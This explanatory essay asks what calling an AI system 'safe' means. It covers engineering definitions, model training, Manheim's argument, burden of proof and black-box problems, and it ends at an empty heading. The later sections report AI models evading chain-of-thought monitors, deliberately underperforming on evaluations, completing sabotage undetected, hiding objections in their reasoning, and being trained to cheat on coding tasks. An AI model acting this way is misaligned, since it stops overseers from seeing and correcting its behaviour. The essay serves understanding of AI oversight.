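# Are AI systems a continuous supply of unknown black boxes, and what would it take to define "safe" for them?

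## What do engineers mean by "safe", and how is a general-purpose AI model made?

A general-purpose AI model is trained software that can do many kinds of task, such as translating, programming or answering medical questions, most of which its developer did not fix in advance. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models and release new ones several times a year. Almost a billion people use them in daily life, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. The report lists poor understanding of how the models work inside as one reason their risks are hard to manage. Engineers call a system a black box when they can observe its inputs and outputs but do not understand, or are not allowed to see, what happens in between. One criticism of the industry is that developers supply a continuous stream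 of black boxes and describe them as safe, although nobody has agreed on what would make one unsafe.

To judge that criticism, a reader needs to know what engineers mean by "safe" and how developers make a model. The word has a fairly settled meaning in engineering. Making a model has little in common with making a valve or an ordinary computer program.

### Harm, hazard, risk and safety

The usual reference for the engineering meaning of "safe" is *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, a short guide for people who draft technical standards. It is published by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC). The guide builds its definition of safety from simpler terms. Harm is injury to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid,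 Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a syringe pump, a hospital device that delivers a drug at a set rate. The hazard is a wrong dose rate, which a sticking valve might cause, and the harm is any resulting injury to the patient.

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The ISO/IEC guide divides the probability into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of the hazardous event, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm once the event has begun. For the pump, these would be how many patients depend on one, how often the rate goes wrong, and how often an alarm or a nurse catches the error in time. A hospital can lower the risk by improving any of these, even if an overdose remains just as dangerous. According to the guide, having few or no accidents so far does not necessarily mean that the risk is low.

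Safety is then "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". A risk is tolerable if people accept it in a particular context, based on society's current values. The guide treats "acceptable" as a synonym, but Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026) prefer "tolerable" in *Managing Inherent Risk*, because "acceptable" can be confused with public acceptance, and the public may not accept even a low risk.

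So a safe product can still hurt someone. The public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, which ISO/IEC call a misunderstanding. They advise drafters to avoid the word where it adds no information and to name the objective instead. For example, "safe floor-covering" becomes "slip resistant floor-covering", and an inspector can test a floor for slipping.

The definition of safety has changed little over time or between industries. The first edition of the ISO/IEC guide defined it as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", a phrase taken from a 1986 vocabulary. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic and programmable safety equipment such as emergency shut-down systems and railway signalling, uses "freedom from unacceptable risk". ISO 26262, its counterpart for road vehicles, uses "absence of unreasonable risk". Braun and colleagues compared civilian and military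 standards and found the intent equivalent. They found absolute definitions in the military standards, where safety means freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage, but in practice those standards also work with tolerable risk.

Safety engineers traditionally looked for failures and assumed that a system working as intended was safe. Carmakers had to drop that assumption when they began to automate driving, because a working camera can miss a pedestrian in fog. They introduced a separate concept, which BSI's *Safety of the intended functionality* (2023) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from shortcomings in the intended function itself or from foreseeable misuse. This variant of "safe" matters more for AI than the others because an AI model that gives dangerous advice usually has no broken part.

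None of these wordings can settle whether a particular pump or car is safe until someone names the harms that count, the conditions of use and the level of risk that people will accept. A note in the IEC's vocabulary for electrical energy storage, for example, leaves the meaning of "not tolerable" to be settled case by case. Automated driving has a more specific definition. Under *Unreasonable risk* (2025), an entry in the CCAM Taxonomy, a glossary for that field, the risk is unreasonable if occupants and other road users face more of it than they would with a manually driven vehicle. The comparison holds for similar services and situations, and only within the "operational design domain", meaning the roads, speeds and weather for which the maker designed the system. People may disagree with that threshold (other fields set theirs as a number), but it is possible to say what accident data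 would show that a vehicle exceeds it.

Whether a system is safe depends on the conditions in which it is used. McDermid and colleagues imagine the same humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home, it moves among frail people who may step in its way, so its designers must limit the force it can exert on contact. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

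*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", which is almost the same as the standard definition. Like the standard definition, it leaves open to whom a risk is unacceptable, and given what other considerations. Habli treats this as a social question that no technical analysis can settle. Debates about AI also include harms that Guide 51 doesn't list, such as discrimination, misinformation and threats to democratic institutions, so anyone who calls an AI system safe has to say whether the claim covers damage to society as well as to people, property and the environment.

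### Specification, verification and validation

ISO/IEC describe a procedure for filling in the form. The engineer identifies the likely users, the intended use and the misuse that can be predicted from ordinary human behaviour. The engineer then identifies the hazards at every stage from installation to disposal and estimates the risk from each. If a risk is not tolerable, the engineer reduces it and estimates again. Changing the design to remove the hazard ranks first. Guards and protective devices rank second, because guards fail and people get round them, and instructions to the user rank last.

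This work produces a specification, which states what a system must do, what it must not do and where people may use it. The IEC (2022), in an introduction to IEC 61508, gives one for a valve on a pressure vessel. To keep the vessel from rupturing, the valve should open in 2 seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar. The valve, with its sensor and electronics, must also be dependable enough to reduce the risk by a factor of 150. If an unprotected vessel would kill someone about once in 10 years, this protection should reduce the rate to about once in 1,500 years.

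Verification means checking that the product meets its specification. A technician raises the pressure on a test rig to 2.6 bar and times the valve. If the valve takes 3 seconds, it has failed. The factor of 150 takes more work to verify because it requires many trials or good failure data on the parts, but evidence can also disprove it. ISO/IEC recommend requirements of this sort in general. For the brakes of a mobile machine, they suggest specifying a stopping distance in metres from 20 km/h, and they advise against subjective words unless the standard defines them.

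Validation checks that the product serves its purpose in real use. Suppose the vessel has corroded and bursts at 2.4 bar, or a chemical reaction inside it raises the pressure so fast that 2 seconds is too long. The valve would pass every test in its specification, and the vessel would still rupture. The IEC cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems, mostly in chemical plants and machinery. The primary cause was in the specification in 44% of cases and in design and implementation in only 15%. The sample is small and includes only systems that failed, so it doesn't show how often specifications are faulty. It does suggest that checking a product only against its specification misses a common cause of accidents.

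The IEC separates random hardware failures, which come from parts degrading, from systematic failures, which come from human mistakes in specifying, programming or maintaining the system. Designers in the 1970s worried mainly about the hardware. Code does not wear out, so its dangerous failures are systematic. Engineers look for them by reading the code against the specification and by running the code. If a program controls the valve, an engineer can find the instruction that opens it at 2.6 bar.

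### How training produces a model

A general-purpose model has no such instruction. It is a neural network, a very long series of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The developer chooses the architecture, which is how the operations fit together. The parameters start at random values, so the output is gibberish at first.

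Training changes the numbers. In the first and largest stage, the developer runs a language model through an enormous quantity of text and has it predict each next word (strictly, each next word or fragment of a word). The model assigns a probability to every candidate. A formula, the training objective, then scores the prediction by a penalty, or loss, commonly −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the text reads "the capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.6. At 0.9 it would be about 0.1. Calculus yields the slope of the loss for each parameter, which is how much the loss would rise if that one number went up slightly, and the training program moves every parameter a small step the other way:

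new value = old value − step size × slope

The program repeats this on batches of text that may add up to trillions of words. To predict text well, a model has to learn grammar, many facts and something of how arguments and computer programs work, none of which programmers enter themselves. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge". The company describes the result as a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher.

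A model fresh from this stage continues text, so developers train it further to answer questions and decline dangerous requests, which they call post-training. They may show the model examples of good answers and adjust the parameters as before. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or another program scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, which lets a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

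The developer specifies the data, the architecture, the training objective, the examples and the scoring. Some developers also publish guidelines for how their models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which, according to McDermid and colleagues, sets out objectives such as benefiting humanity and complying with the law, rules such as protecting people's privacy, and default behaviours. The Model Spec mainly guides the people who train the model, whereas the valve's controller carries out its specification line by line. The guidance affects the model's behaviour only so far as training instils it. When a model refuses to explain how to make a poison, engineers cannot find a rule that produced the refusal, as they can find "at 2.6 bar, open" in the valve's controller.

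The developer leaves other things entirely unspecified. It does not choose what each parameter contributes or draw up the full list of tasks the model will be able to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. The developer also does not usually limit the model to one purpose or setting. Habli sees a gap in all AI work between what people want from the technology and the concrete specification they build it to. For general-purpose models, he thinks the gap is partly deliberate, because developers often present the technology as independent of context and avoid tying it to a defined use. They have an obvious commercial reason to do this, since a model with more uses can be sold to more customers. But it leaves the conditions of use unspecified, and the definition of safety depends on them.

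### The model and the system around it

People do not use a model on its own. The European Union's AI Act treats a model as an essential component of an AI system, but not as a system by itself. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents along with the academic literature, and found that many of them blurred the boundary between the two terms. They propose that the model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture, and that the system consists of the model plus everything else, including at least an interface through which inputs and outputs pass. The other components may include filters that block certain requests, standing instructions from the company that runs the service, a search engine, or permission to send e-mail and run programs. Under this definition, an AI agent, which carries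 out tasks with limited human oversight, is typically a system, and the European Commission interprets the Act the same way.

One model can be used in many systems, and the risks differ between them, as they do for the robot in the care home and the factory. A wrong command from a chatbot does nothing until somebody runs it, but an agent with access to a company's servers may execute it directly. Engineers and AI developers disagree about whether it makes sense to call a model safe before anyone has built it into a system, and courts and regulators have already had to deal with the boundary between the two.

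Sun and colleagues discuss a case in which a Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the application's developer rather than the underlying model because it found that components of the application had elicited the behaviour. The Italian Data Protection Authority faced the opposite problem in 2023, when it banned ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.5, the model behind the service at the time. The authority let ChatGPT return after OpenAI added disclosures. These changed the system but could not remove any personal data that may have remained in the model's parameters.

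## Can a system be called safe if no one has said what would make it unsafe?

An engineer who calls a pressure valve safe can name the pressure at which it should open and a test that it could have failed. In *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* (2023), a post on the internet forum LessWrong, the policy researcher David Manheim argued that people who call a language model safe can name neither a limit nor a test. By "cannot be unsafe" he meant that these people have not said what result would prove them wrong, not that the models are harmless.

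### Manheim's argument

The reasoning has five steps:

1. To verify a system is to check it against requirements, written or at least implicit. The check makes sense only if the system could fail it.
2. Language models have nothing like a specification of what they must do, what they must not do and where people may use them.
3. So nobody can verify that a language model is safe. Testers can look for faults they already know about, but they have no line between a pass and a fail.
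4. To call a system safe is to claim to know that it would pass such a check.
5. So the claim that a language model is safe has no content.

The post leaves out step 4, although the conclusion depends on it. Manheim supplied something close to it in the comments, where he said he generally takes "safe" as a claim about something the speaker knows.

He illustrates step 1 with a metal rod. A manufacturer may rate a rod for a maximum load, a length of time and a range of temperatures, and a laboratory can test all three. Suppose a shelf needs a rod that will hold 200 kg for 1,000 hours at up to 30°C and sag by no more than 2 mm. The laboratory hangs the weight, warms the rod to 30°C and measures the sag after 1,000 hours. A rod that has sagged by 3 mm fails. A rod that passes might still fail at 300°C, so a rod for a furnace needs a different test. Each result applies to one use, and the requirements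 come from the larger structure that the rod will support.

One commenter doubted that this applies to language models, because everybody knows what a car is for but nobody knows all the purposes of a language model. Manheim replied that a rod's maker doesn't know what buyers will do with it either. The commenter then pointed out that almost everything a rod does can be described with very little information, and Manheim replied that cars behave in complex ways and still have clear safety standards. Both of Manheim's replies are correct, but a rod is simple and a car has one main use. A language model is complicated and has many uses, and neither example shows how to write a specification for that.

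### Three claims in one

The post runs together three claims that need different evidence:

- It is meaningless to call a language model safe.
- Nobody is justified in calling a language model safe.
- A language model is unsafe if its developer releases it without a safety standard.

If a stranger says that an unlabeled bottle of clear liquid is safe to drink, the claim is meaningful because everyone knows what poisoning is. Without a label, the stranger has no grounds for the claim, but it could still be true, since the bottle may well contain water.

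A commenter used the rod to make a similar point about missing standards. Suppose a car contains a rod that meets a safety standard. Most people would say the car would be exactly as safe if nobody had ever written the standard, even if it would be foolish to fit the rod without one. Another commenter added that a simple web page isn't unsafe just because it comes with no verification and no list of permitted uses. Manheim agreed that some things are safe and others unsafe despite our ignorance, so he can't infer that a model is unsafe just because it has no standard.

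One could defend part of the claim by treating risk as dependent on what people know. Suppose one in 50 of a foundry's rods has a hidden crack. A driver who fits an untested rod has a 2% chance of getting a cracked one, which a good test would have removed. But the 2% comes from the foundry's record of cracked rods. Without such a record, the risk is unknown, which is a good reason for caution but is not the same as a high risk.

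### Does the claim mean anything?

Nobody has written a safety standard for grizzly bears, but a commenter observed that people know how bears typically act, give advice on how to behave around them, and can talk sensibly about when a bear is safe. If something reliably causes serious harm to the people who meet it, that is enough to call it unsafe. Manheim answered that anyone who knows this much already has a clear idea of how the thing would be unsafe and a way to check. He said his point was only that people can't determine whether something is safe if they don't know what safe and unsafe would be. His post had gone further, asking for a relevant standard, proof that the model had passed it, and instructions not to use the model for anything else.

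Manheim then compared "safe" with a made-up word, "qwrgz". If somebody calls an object qwrgz, a listener can't agree or disagree and can only ask what the word means. The commenter replied that people do share some criteria for safety, since almost everyone would call a system unsafe, without further specification, if it killed 99% of life on Earth over ten years. Manheim accepted this as an informal but concrete way for a system to be unsafe.

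The word "safe" cannot get all its meaning from written standards, because we need its ordinary meaning to judge the standards themselves. If a bridge passed every test in its standard and then collapsed in a light wind, engineers would conclude that the standard was bad. They could do so only because they already knew what an unsafe bridge was. One participant in the thread asked how anyone could judge whether a standard was sufficient if it made no sense to discuss safety in ordinary terms.

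The ordinary sense of "safe" is less help with AI than with buildings. Another participant suggested that for a building it means "doesn't collapse", which engineers can break down into the strength of each beam, while for a system that works through language it covers every type of harm. One reply was that building safety also includes radon, air quality and fire exits. Manheim thought the wider range of harms only makes it harder to claim that an AI system is safe, and does not excuse a developer who has no account of the risks at all.

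Late in the exchange he offered a weaker title for the post, to the effect that if nobody could reasonably call a system unsafe in some specific way, nobody can call it safe in that way either. The commenter who had raised the bear preferred this version. Under it, the speaker has only to name a failure, not provide a standard. It still applies to people who, as Manheim put it, mean by "safe" no more than "I haven't been convinced that it's going to fail and hurt anyone." The same commenter thought some real statements were much closer to meaningless, such as the remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-4 was the safest model yet.

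Dobbe (2025) revived a version of the stronger claim in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*. He argued that safety belongs to a whole system, including its users and the organisation around them, and that nobody can make any claim about safety without that context. He called "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. Jeffrey Snover, in *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, a post that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026) publicised, also wants engineers to stop asking whether AI is safe and ask how to build safe systems with AI components. He points out that a hard disk comes with a sheet listing its error rates and expected time to failure, and he calls understanding the components' flaws the hardest step today.

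Dobbe is right that most harms depend on the setting, but some depend on it very little. If a model gives a working recipe for a nerve agent to anyone who asks, it has failed in almost every setting where the public can reach it. A developer who says a model will not do this has made a meaningful claim about the model, and a tester could prove it false.

### What would justify the claim?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, tried to make GPT-4 do dangerous things and failed. A commenter argued that this was evidence of safety even without a standard, because ARC would have been more likely to succeed if the model were easier to use for harm.

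Probability theory supports the commenter. Let p be the probability, before the test, that a model will do some specific dangerous thing, and let d be the probability that the test would reveal this if it were true. Assume that the test never raises a false alarm. If the testers find nothing, the probability that the model is dangerous in this way becomes

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose p is 20%. If the test would catch the problem 70% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability to about 7%. If the test would catch it only 10% of the time, the probability falls to about 18%, so the testers learn almost nothing. The testers can't do this calculation until someone has said which dangerous behaviour p refers to. Failed attempts to cause harm are therefore evidence about particular failures, which fits the weaker title that Manheim offered.

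Another commenter valued ARC's result but thought it suggested only that GPT-4 was unlikely to fail in certain dangerous ways, unless someone built it into a system that was already dangerous. The commenter compared it to a carmaker's proof that the entertainment system will never take over the steering and drive off a cliff. Manheim mostly agreed, but warned that carmakers isolate entertainment systems from the controls less well than one would expect, which means a hazard can be real even if it seems too silly to test for.

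He also called such tests a great idea and said their existence implied that models could do badly on them. This is hard to reconcile with the post, which calls even exploring a model's safety meaningless without a standard. A critic in the thread noticed the conflict and thought Manheim was relying on outdated engineering. The critic argued that standards for AI were impossible and unnecessary, since fields that have them still "drift into failure", safety researchers' term for the way organisations wear down their safety margins through many small compromises. Manheim replied that this shows standards to be insufficient, not unnecessary. His logic was right, since people still die in cars with seat belts and nobody concludes that the belts are useless. The critic then conceded that standards work like checklists and reduce the number of incidents, but wanted to stop companies from saying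 that a system is safe because it complies with one.

A developer can justifiably say that a model is unlikely to fail in a particular way if they have named the failure and run a test that would probably have revealed it. Calling the model "safe" without naming any failure goes beyond the evidence, however many tests they have run.

Step 2 of the original argument also needs updating, because developers have now named some of what would count as dangerous. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, count twelve leading companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that long-established principles of safety engineering would already rule out many AI systems for critical uses, and that looser risk thresholds for AI are weakening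 those principles. If so, part of the problem is that people have set existing criteria aside.

### "No science of safe AI"

Naming a failure doesn't help much if nobody can estimate how likely it is. This is a central complaint of the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank. Janků, Reddel and colleagues call safe AI an unsolved scientific problem in *We have no science of safe AI*. They use "science" to mean theories that would let developers anticipate risks, whereas today developers mostly fix known faults.

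They would base the required level of safety on what a model can do. They reject the approach regulators take to medicines and aircraft, which sets the level by use, because one model may both design an aircraft and test a drug. They compare such a model to a pencil that could turn into a gun, which no theatre would let in. Under their approach, a drone that can carry heavy loads should get the same scrutiny as a military one, even if its owner bought it for family photographs.

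To see whether anyone could set such a level today, Janků and colleagues borrow a scheme from car electronics that rates a risk on three factors:

| Factor | Meaning in their scheme | Their finding for advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How large the harm could be | Potentially very large, for example a failure of power supplies that affects millions |
| Exposure | How likely the system is to fail | No robust estimates, because developers cannot explain or predict what the models do |
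| Controllability | How far people can intervene | No standard measure, and no standard test of whether people can shut a system down or change its objective |

They conclude that there is not enough information to set a level of safety for advanced AI, but this confuses setting a limit with showing that a model meets it. People can decide what chance of a nationwide blackout they would accept before anyone knows how to measure the chance that a model will cause one. Without that measurement, no one can show that the model meets the limit. The severity rating also rests largely on models they expect in the near future, so it is weaker evidence about existing ones. Their evidence therefore supports the view that claims of safety are unjustified, but not that such claims are meaningless.

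Janků and colleagues recommend safety cases as a partial remedy. These are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the version they describe. A developer might argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe. If the model becomes too capable for that argument, the developer has to argue that control measures would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to cause harm even though it could. For much more powerful systems, the argument might rest on the judgement of credible AI advisers. Janků and colleagues admit that the method is in its infancy, but it does at least require a developer to say which catastrophe the argument rules out and why.

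### Who has to prove it?

When nobody can show that a product is safe or that it is dangerous, whether it can be sold depends on who has the burden of proof. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, put that burden on the developer in his *Written Testimony* (2023) to a US Senate subcommittee. He cited nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches, where he said the provider must show that a product meets specified safety criteria before selling it. He accepted that a product would stay off the market if its provider couldn't do that.

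Russell's rule assumes that someone has specified the criteria. But he admitted that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the AI systems that put humanity's survival at risk, or how to identify the earlier systems whose further development might lead to them. Because no evidence could satisfy a criterion that doesn't exist, a strict reading of his rule would forbid every advanced model.

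Russell avoided this by listing basic requirements that regulators could enforce in the meantime. A system must not copy itself, break into other computers, help people develop biological or chemical weapons, or defame real people. Its provider must also have a working way to shut down the system and any copies. If a system broke one of these rules, the provider would have to withdraw it from the market. Russell called the requirements necessary but not sufficient for safety, so a system that met all of them could still be unsafe in other ways. People can therefore agree on some of what makes an AI system unsafe before they can define a safe one.

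*Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends the strictest safety standards wherever developers lack techniques to identify all the risks, just as biologists do with a virus of unknown lethality. The comparison is of limited help because AI developers would first have to write those standards, while biologists already have theirs, with defined laboratory rules.

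The downside of putting the burden on developers depends on what people would lose if a model stayed off the market. Russell himself thought general-purpose AI might eventually raise world output tenfold. Someone who expects benefits on that scale and thinks catastrophe very unlikely will see little sense in waiting for a proof that nobody can yet give. Someone who takes extinction seriously will reply that the benefits can wait because extinction is irreversible. A definition of "safe" won't settle this disagreement, because it is about probabilities and values.

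Even when developers offer evidence, outsiders often can't check it. Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish descriptive claims, such as that a model refuses 94% of the harmful requests in a test set, from normative ones, such as that the model is safe enough to release. The normative claim depends on someone deciding that 94% is enough. They find that companies often withhold the requests and the reasons for the threshold, and almost never publish the protocol behind a statement such as "external testers found no serious help with biological weapons". Their ratings of how well outsiders can reproduce different kinds of claim are judgements rather than measurements, but they also cite a transparency index on which developers averaged 40 out of 100 in 2025.

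Vishwarupe and colleagues' best example is a fairly open release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies including the UK's AI Security Institute published evaluations. But Vishwarupe and colleagues note that key parts of the risk assessment were redacted, and that no third party could reproduce the results that mattered for safety. The results may still be true, and some secrecy is sensible, since a published test for weapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon. The researchers propose that authors show such material to reviewers in confidence. If that is impossible, authors could mention the result as background but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release. The proposal covers papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, so a company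 could still make the same argument in its own announcement.

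## Are AI systems black boxes, and does that make them unsafe?

Redacted reports are one reason to call an AI model a black box. But if Anthropic published every test result and record it holds, readers still couldn't work out how the model arrives at its answers, and it could still do things that nobody expected. People use "black box" for three different problems:

- Nobody understands the mechanism that turns the input into the output.
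- The company understands or records more than it discloses.
- Nobody can predict the behaviour before observing it.

Each problem can occur without the others. Doctors knew for decades that aspirin relieved headaches before anyone knew how. Most customers don't know how a vending machine works, but its maker does. The physics of the weather is well understood, yet no forecaster can say whether it will rain in London six weeks from today. General-purpose AI models have all three problems to some degree, and solving one may not help with the others.

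### Secrecy and surprises

Secrecy is the easiest to fix, because a company can publish what it has. Salvaggio (2025) points out in *The Black Box Myth* that companies know what data they trained a model on, how they assessed that data and what standing instructions they give the model. In his example, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, got its distinctive character from a hidden instruction to provide "truthful and based insights", which people can read without a theory of neural networks.

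The sociologist Alondra Nelson made a related charge in a 2026 conference talk. According to *When the “Black Box Problem” Becomes the Default Message*, a forum post about the talk, she argued that AI companies blur the line between what nobody can know about their models and what the companies know but withhold. The withheld material includes unpublished research, the findings of testers who attacked the models, and logs from internal monitoring. She thinks the blurring looks intentional. Her examples show that companies keep useful information to themselves but don't establish a motive.

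Unpredictability is harder to judge, because developers can predict some things quite well. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* argued that the effects of training are fairly regular. For instance, every language model that plays chess well has had a lot of chess in its training data. The commenter compared developers to rocket engineers, who can't steer the exhaust once it has ignited but can shape the rocket so that the exhaust does what they want.

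These are predictions about general tendencies. An insurer can estimate how many houses in a city will burn down next year without knowing which ones, and a developer can similarly expect that more training on code will make a model better at programming. But safety engineers need to know about particular failures, and to find them a developer usually has to test the finished model. OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6 Astra, writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, which makes it harder to monitor. OpenAI told Axios that it had not intended this (*AI models are becoming unknowable*).

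### What interpretability can explain

Salvaggio also says we know how language models work: they link words through numbers and tend to repeat the most common patterns in their training data. But we can know this about language models in general without knowing what procedure a particular model follows when it answers a question, just as someone can understand transistors without knowing what program a computer is running.

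Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the procedure a model follows from its parameters and internal activity. They look for features, which are patterns of activity that represent a concept, and circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a recognisable task. They have explained how GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by today's standards, completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some components detect that one name occurs twice, others suppress that name, and others copy the remaining one. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) cites such results as evidence that networks contain structured mechanisms that people can sometimes reverse-engineer. But most of the detailed work covers small models, narrow tasks or artificial tests, and the review describes a substantial gap between this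 work and explaining planning or deception in the largest systems.

Researchers at Anthropic have narrowed the gap a little. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, searched Claude Sonnet 4.5 for concepts that the model is in a position to put into words, whether or not it does so. A language model processes text in layers, and after each layer its state at a given word is a long list of numbers, h. The researchers calculated how much the state at the final layer would change if each number in h rose slightly. Mathematicians call the table of these slopes a Jacobian. Averaging it over many word positions in 1,000 texts gave a single table, J, for each layer. They then applied the model's own last step, W, which turns a final state into a score for every word in its vocabulary:

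word scores = W × normalise(J × h)

The highest-scoring words describe the layer's contents at that moment. Averaging removes effects specific to one text and leaves the model's general tendency to produce a word when its state contains a given pattern.

The researchers also edited the state, because a label doesn't prove that the model uses the labelled concept. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The method picked out "spider" partway through the layers, although that word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

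In a larger test, they asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's internal representation of a different sport into the part their method could read, which accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. They scaled both parts to equal strength and swapped in one at a time. The readable part put the new sport among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. In another experiment, they suppressed the most active readable patterns throughout the text. Performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, but the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

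The swaps are good evidence because they changed the answers in the way the explanation predicted. But the explanation covers a small part of the model. The readable patterns accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in its activity at any layer. The method can name only concepts that match a single entry in the vocabulary, and nobody can make sense of some of its readings. The researchers also can't predict which tasks will depend on the readable patterns.

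Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the method could detect bad behaviour, using a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake" and "secretly" showed up strongly inside this model and almost never inside a normal one. But Gurnee's team already knew what was wrong with the model and counted words from a prepared list, which is much easier than finding a fault that nobody suspects. They don't claim that such monitoring would be enough. If training reinforces a bad habit for long enough, it might become automatic and bypass the readable patterns, as the model's grammar does.

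Anthropic was studying its own product, so outside checks matter. It invited several experts to respond and published the replies of Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One of the experts, Neel Nanda, who leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose parameters are public. He expects the method to be useful for suggesting hypotheses about odd behaviour, but also to miss important things and raise many false alarms. He says almost no existing technique reliably flags everything that matters.

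Interpretability is also slow work for people, and it gets slower as models grow. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tested whether AI agents could do some of it. The researchers built agents on four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and gave them circuits to explain. One circuit came from a two-layer model that tracks what fraction of the text so far consists of the symbol "x". The agents produced useful explanations, although no model was best throughout. The result is modest because the agents didn't have to find the circuits themselves, and a two-layer model has very few layers. The explanations also come from systems that nobody fully understands, so people would still have to check them.

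Even a correct explanation of a model's behaviour may not help engineers fix a fault. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that researchers who have located and confirmed a mechanism in a model can't necessarily control the behaviour it produces, and that a change that works in one model may not work in another. Agents are even harder to explain. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most successful explanations so far come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, whereas an agent on the web meets new inputs at every step. Researchers therefore understand some of how current models work, but most of it is still unknown.

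### Reading what a model writes

Developers can follow a model's reasoning more easily by reading its chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer. A standard language model uses a fixed number of layers to produce each new word, which limits how much it can compute before writing that word. To reason for longer, it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back, much as people do in long division. A long plan should therefore leave a trace in text that a person or another program can check.

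OpenAI has relied on the chain of thought, and has said that reading it helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour. Gizmodo reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, and several colleagues co-wrote a 2025 paper calling the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

One weakness is that the text may not match the computation. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work at Anthropic in which a model's account of how it added numbers had little to do with how it had added them. The text can also leave things out. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, then forced it to begin its answer with the option it normally rejected. Their method detected a strong "BUT" inside the model at that point. In 88% of cases the model still argued for the imposed option, so a reader of the text would have seen no objection.

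The other weakness is that a model may come to write less down, or to write more guardedly. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September, the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation, and sometimes complete certain sabotage tasks, without being detected. The Stack quotes the model card, the technical report released with Astra, as describing a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow the chain of thought.

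Reassuringly, OpenAI mostly saw the evasion when it had told the model to evade, and it found no sign of hidden messages inside innocent-looking text. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. This probably reflects a real improvement, because OpenAI monitors a model's actions as well as its reasoning. But a model that reveals less would be flagged less often even if its behaviour hadn't changed, so it is hard to tell how much behaviour improved.

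The cause is in dispute. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses a looped Transformer, a design that can run text through the same layers several times before the model writes the next word. Such a model could do more of its reasoning without writing it down. According to Axios, OpenAI disputes the reporting and denies that Astra's thinking takes place in a hidden layer. Several experts in Fortune's article worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read any of the reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, called for an industry-wide standard on monitoring the chain of thought. Pachocki expects monitoring to keep getting harder.

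### The argument from powerful black boxes

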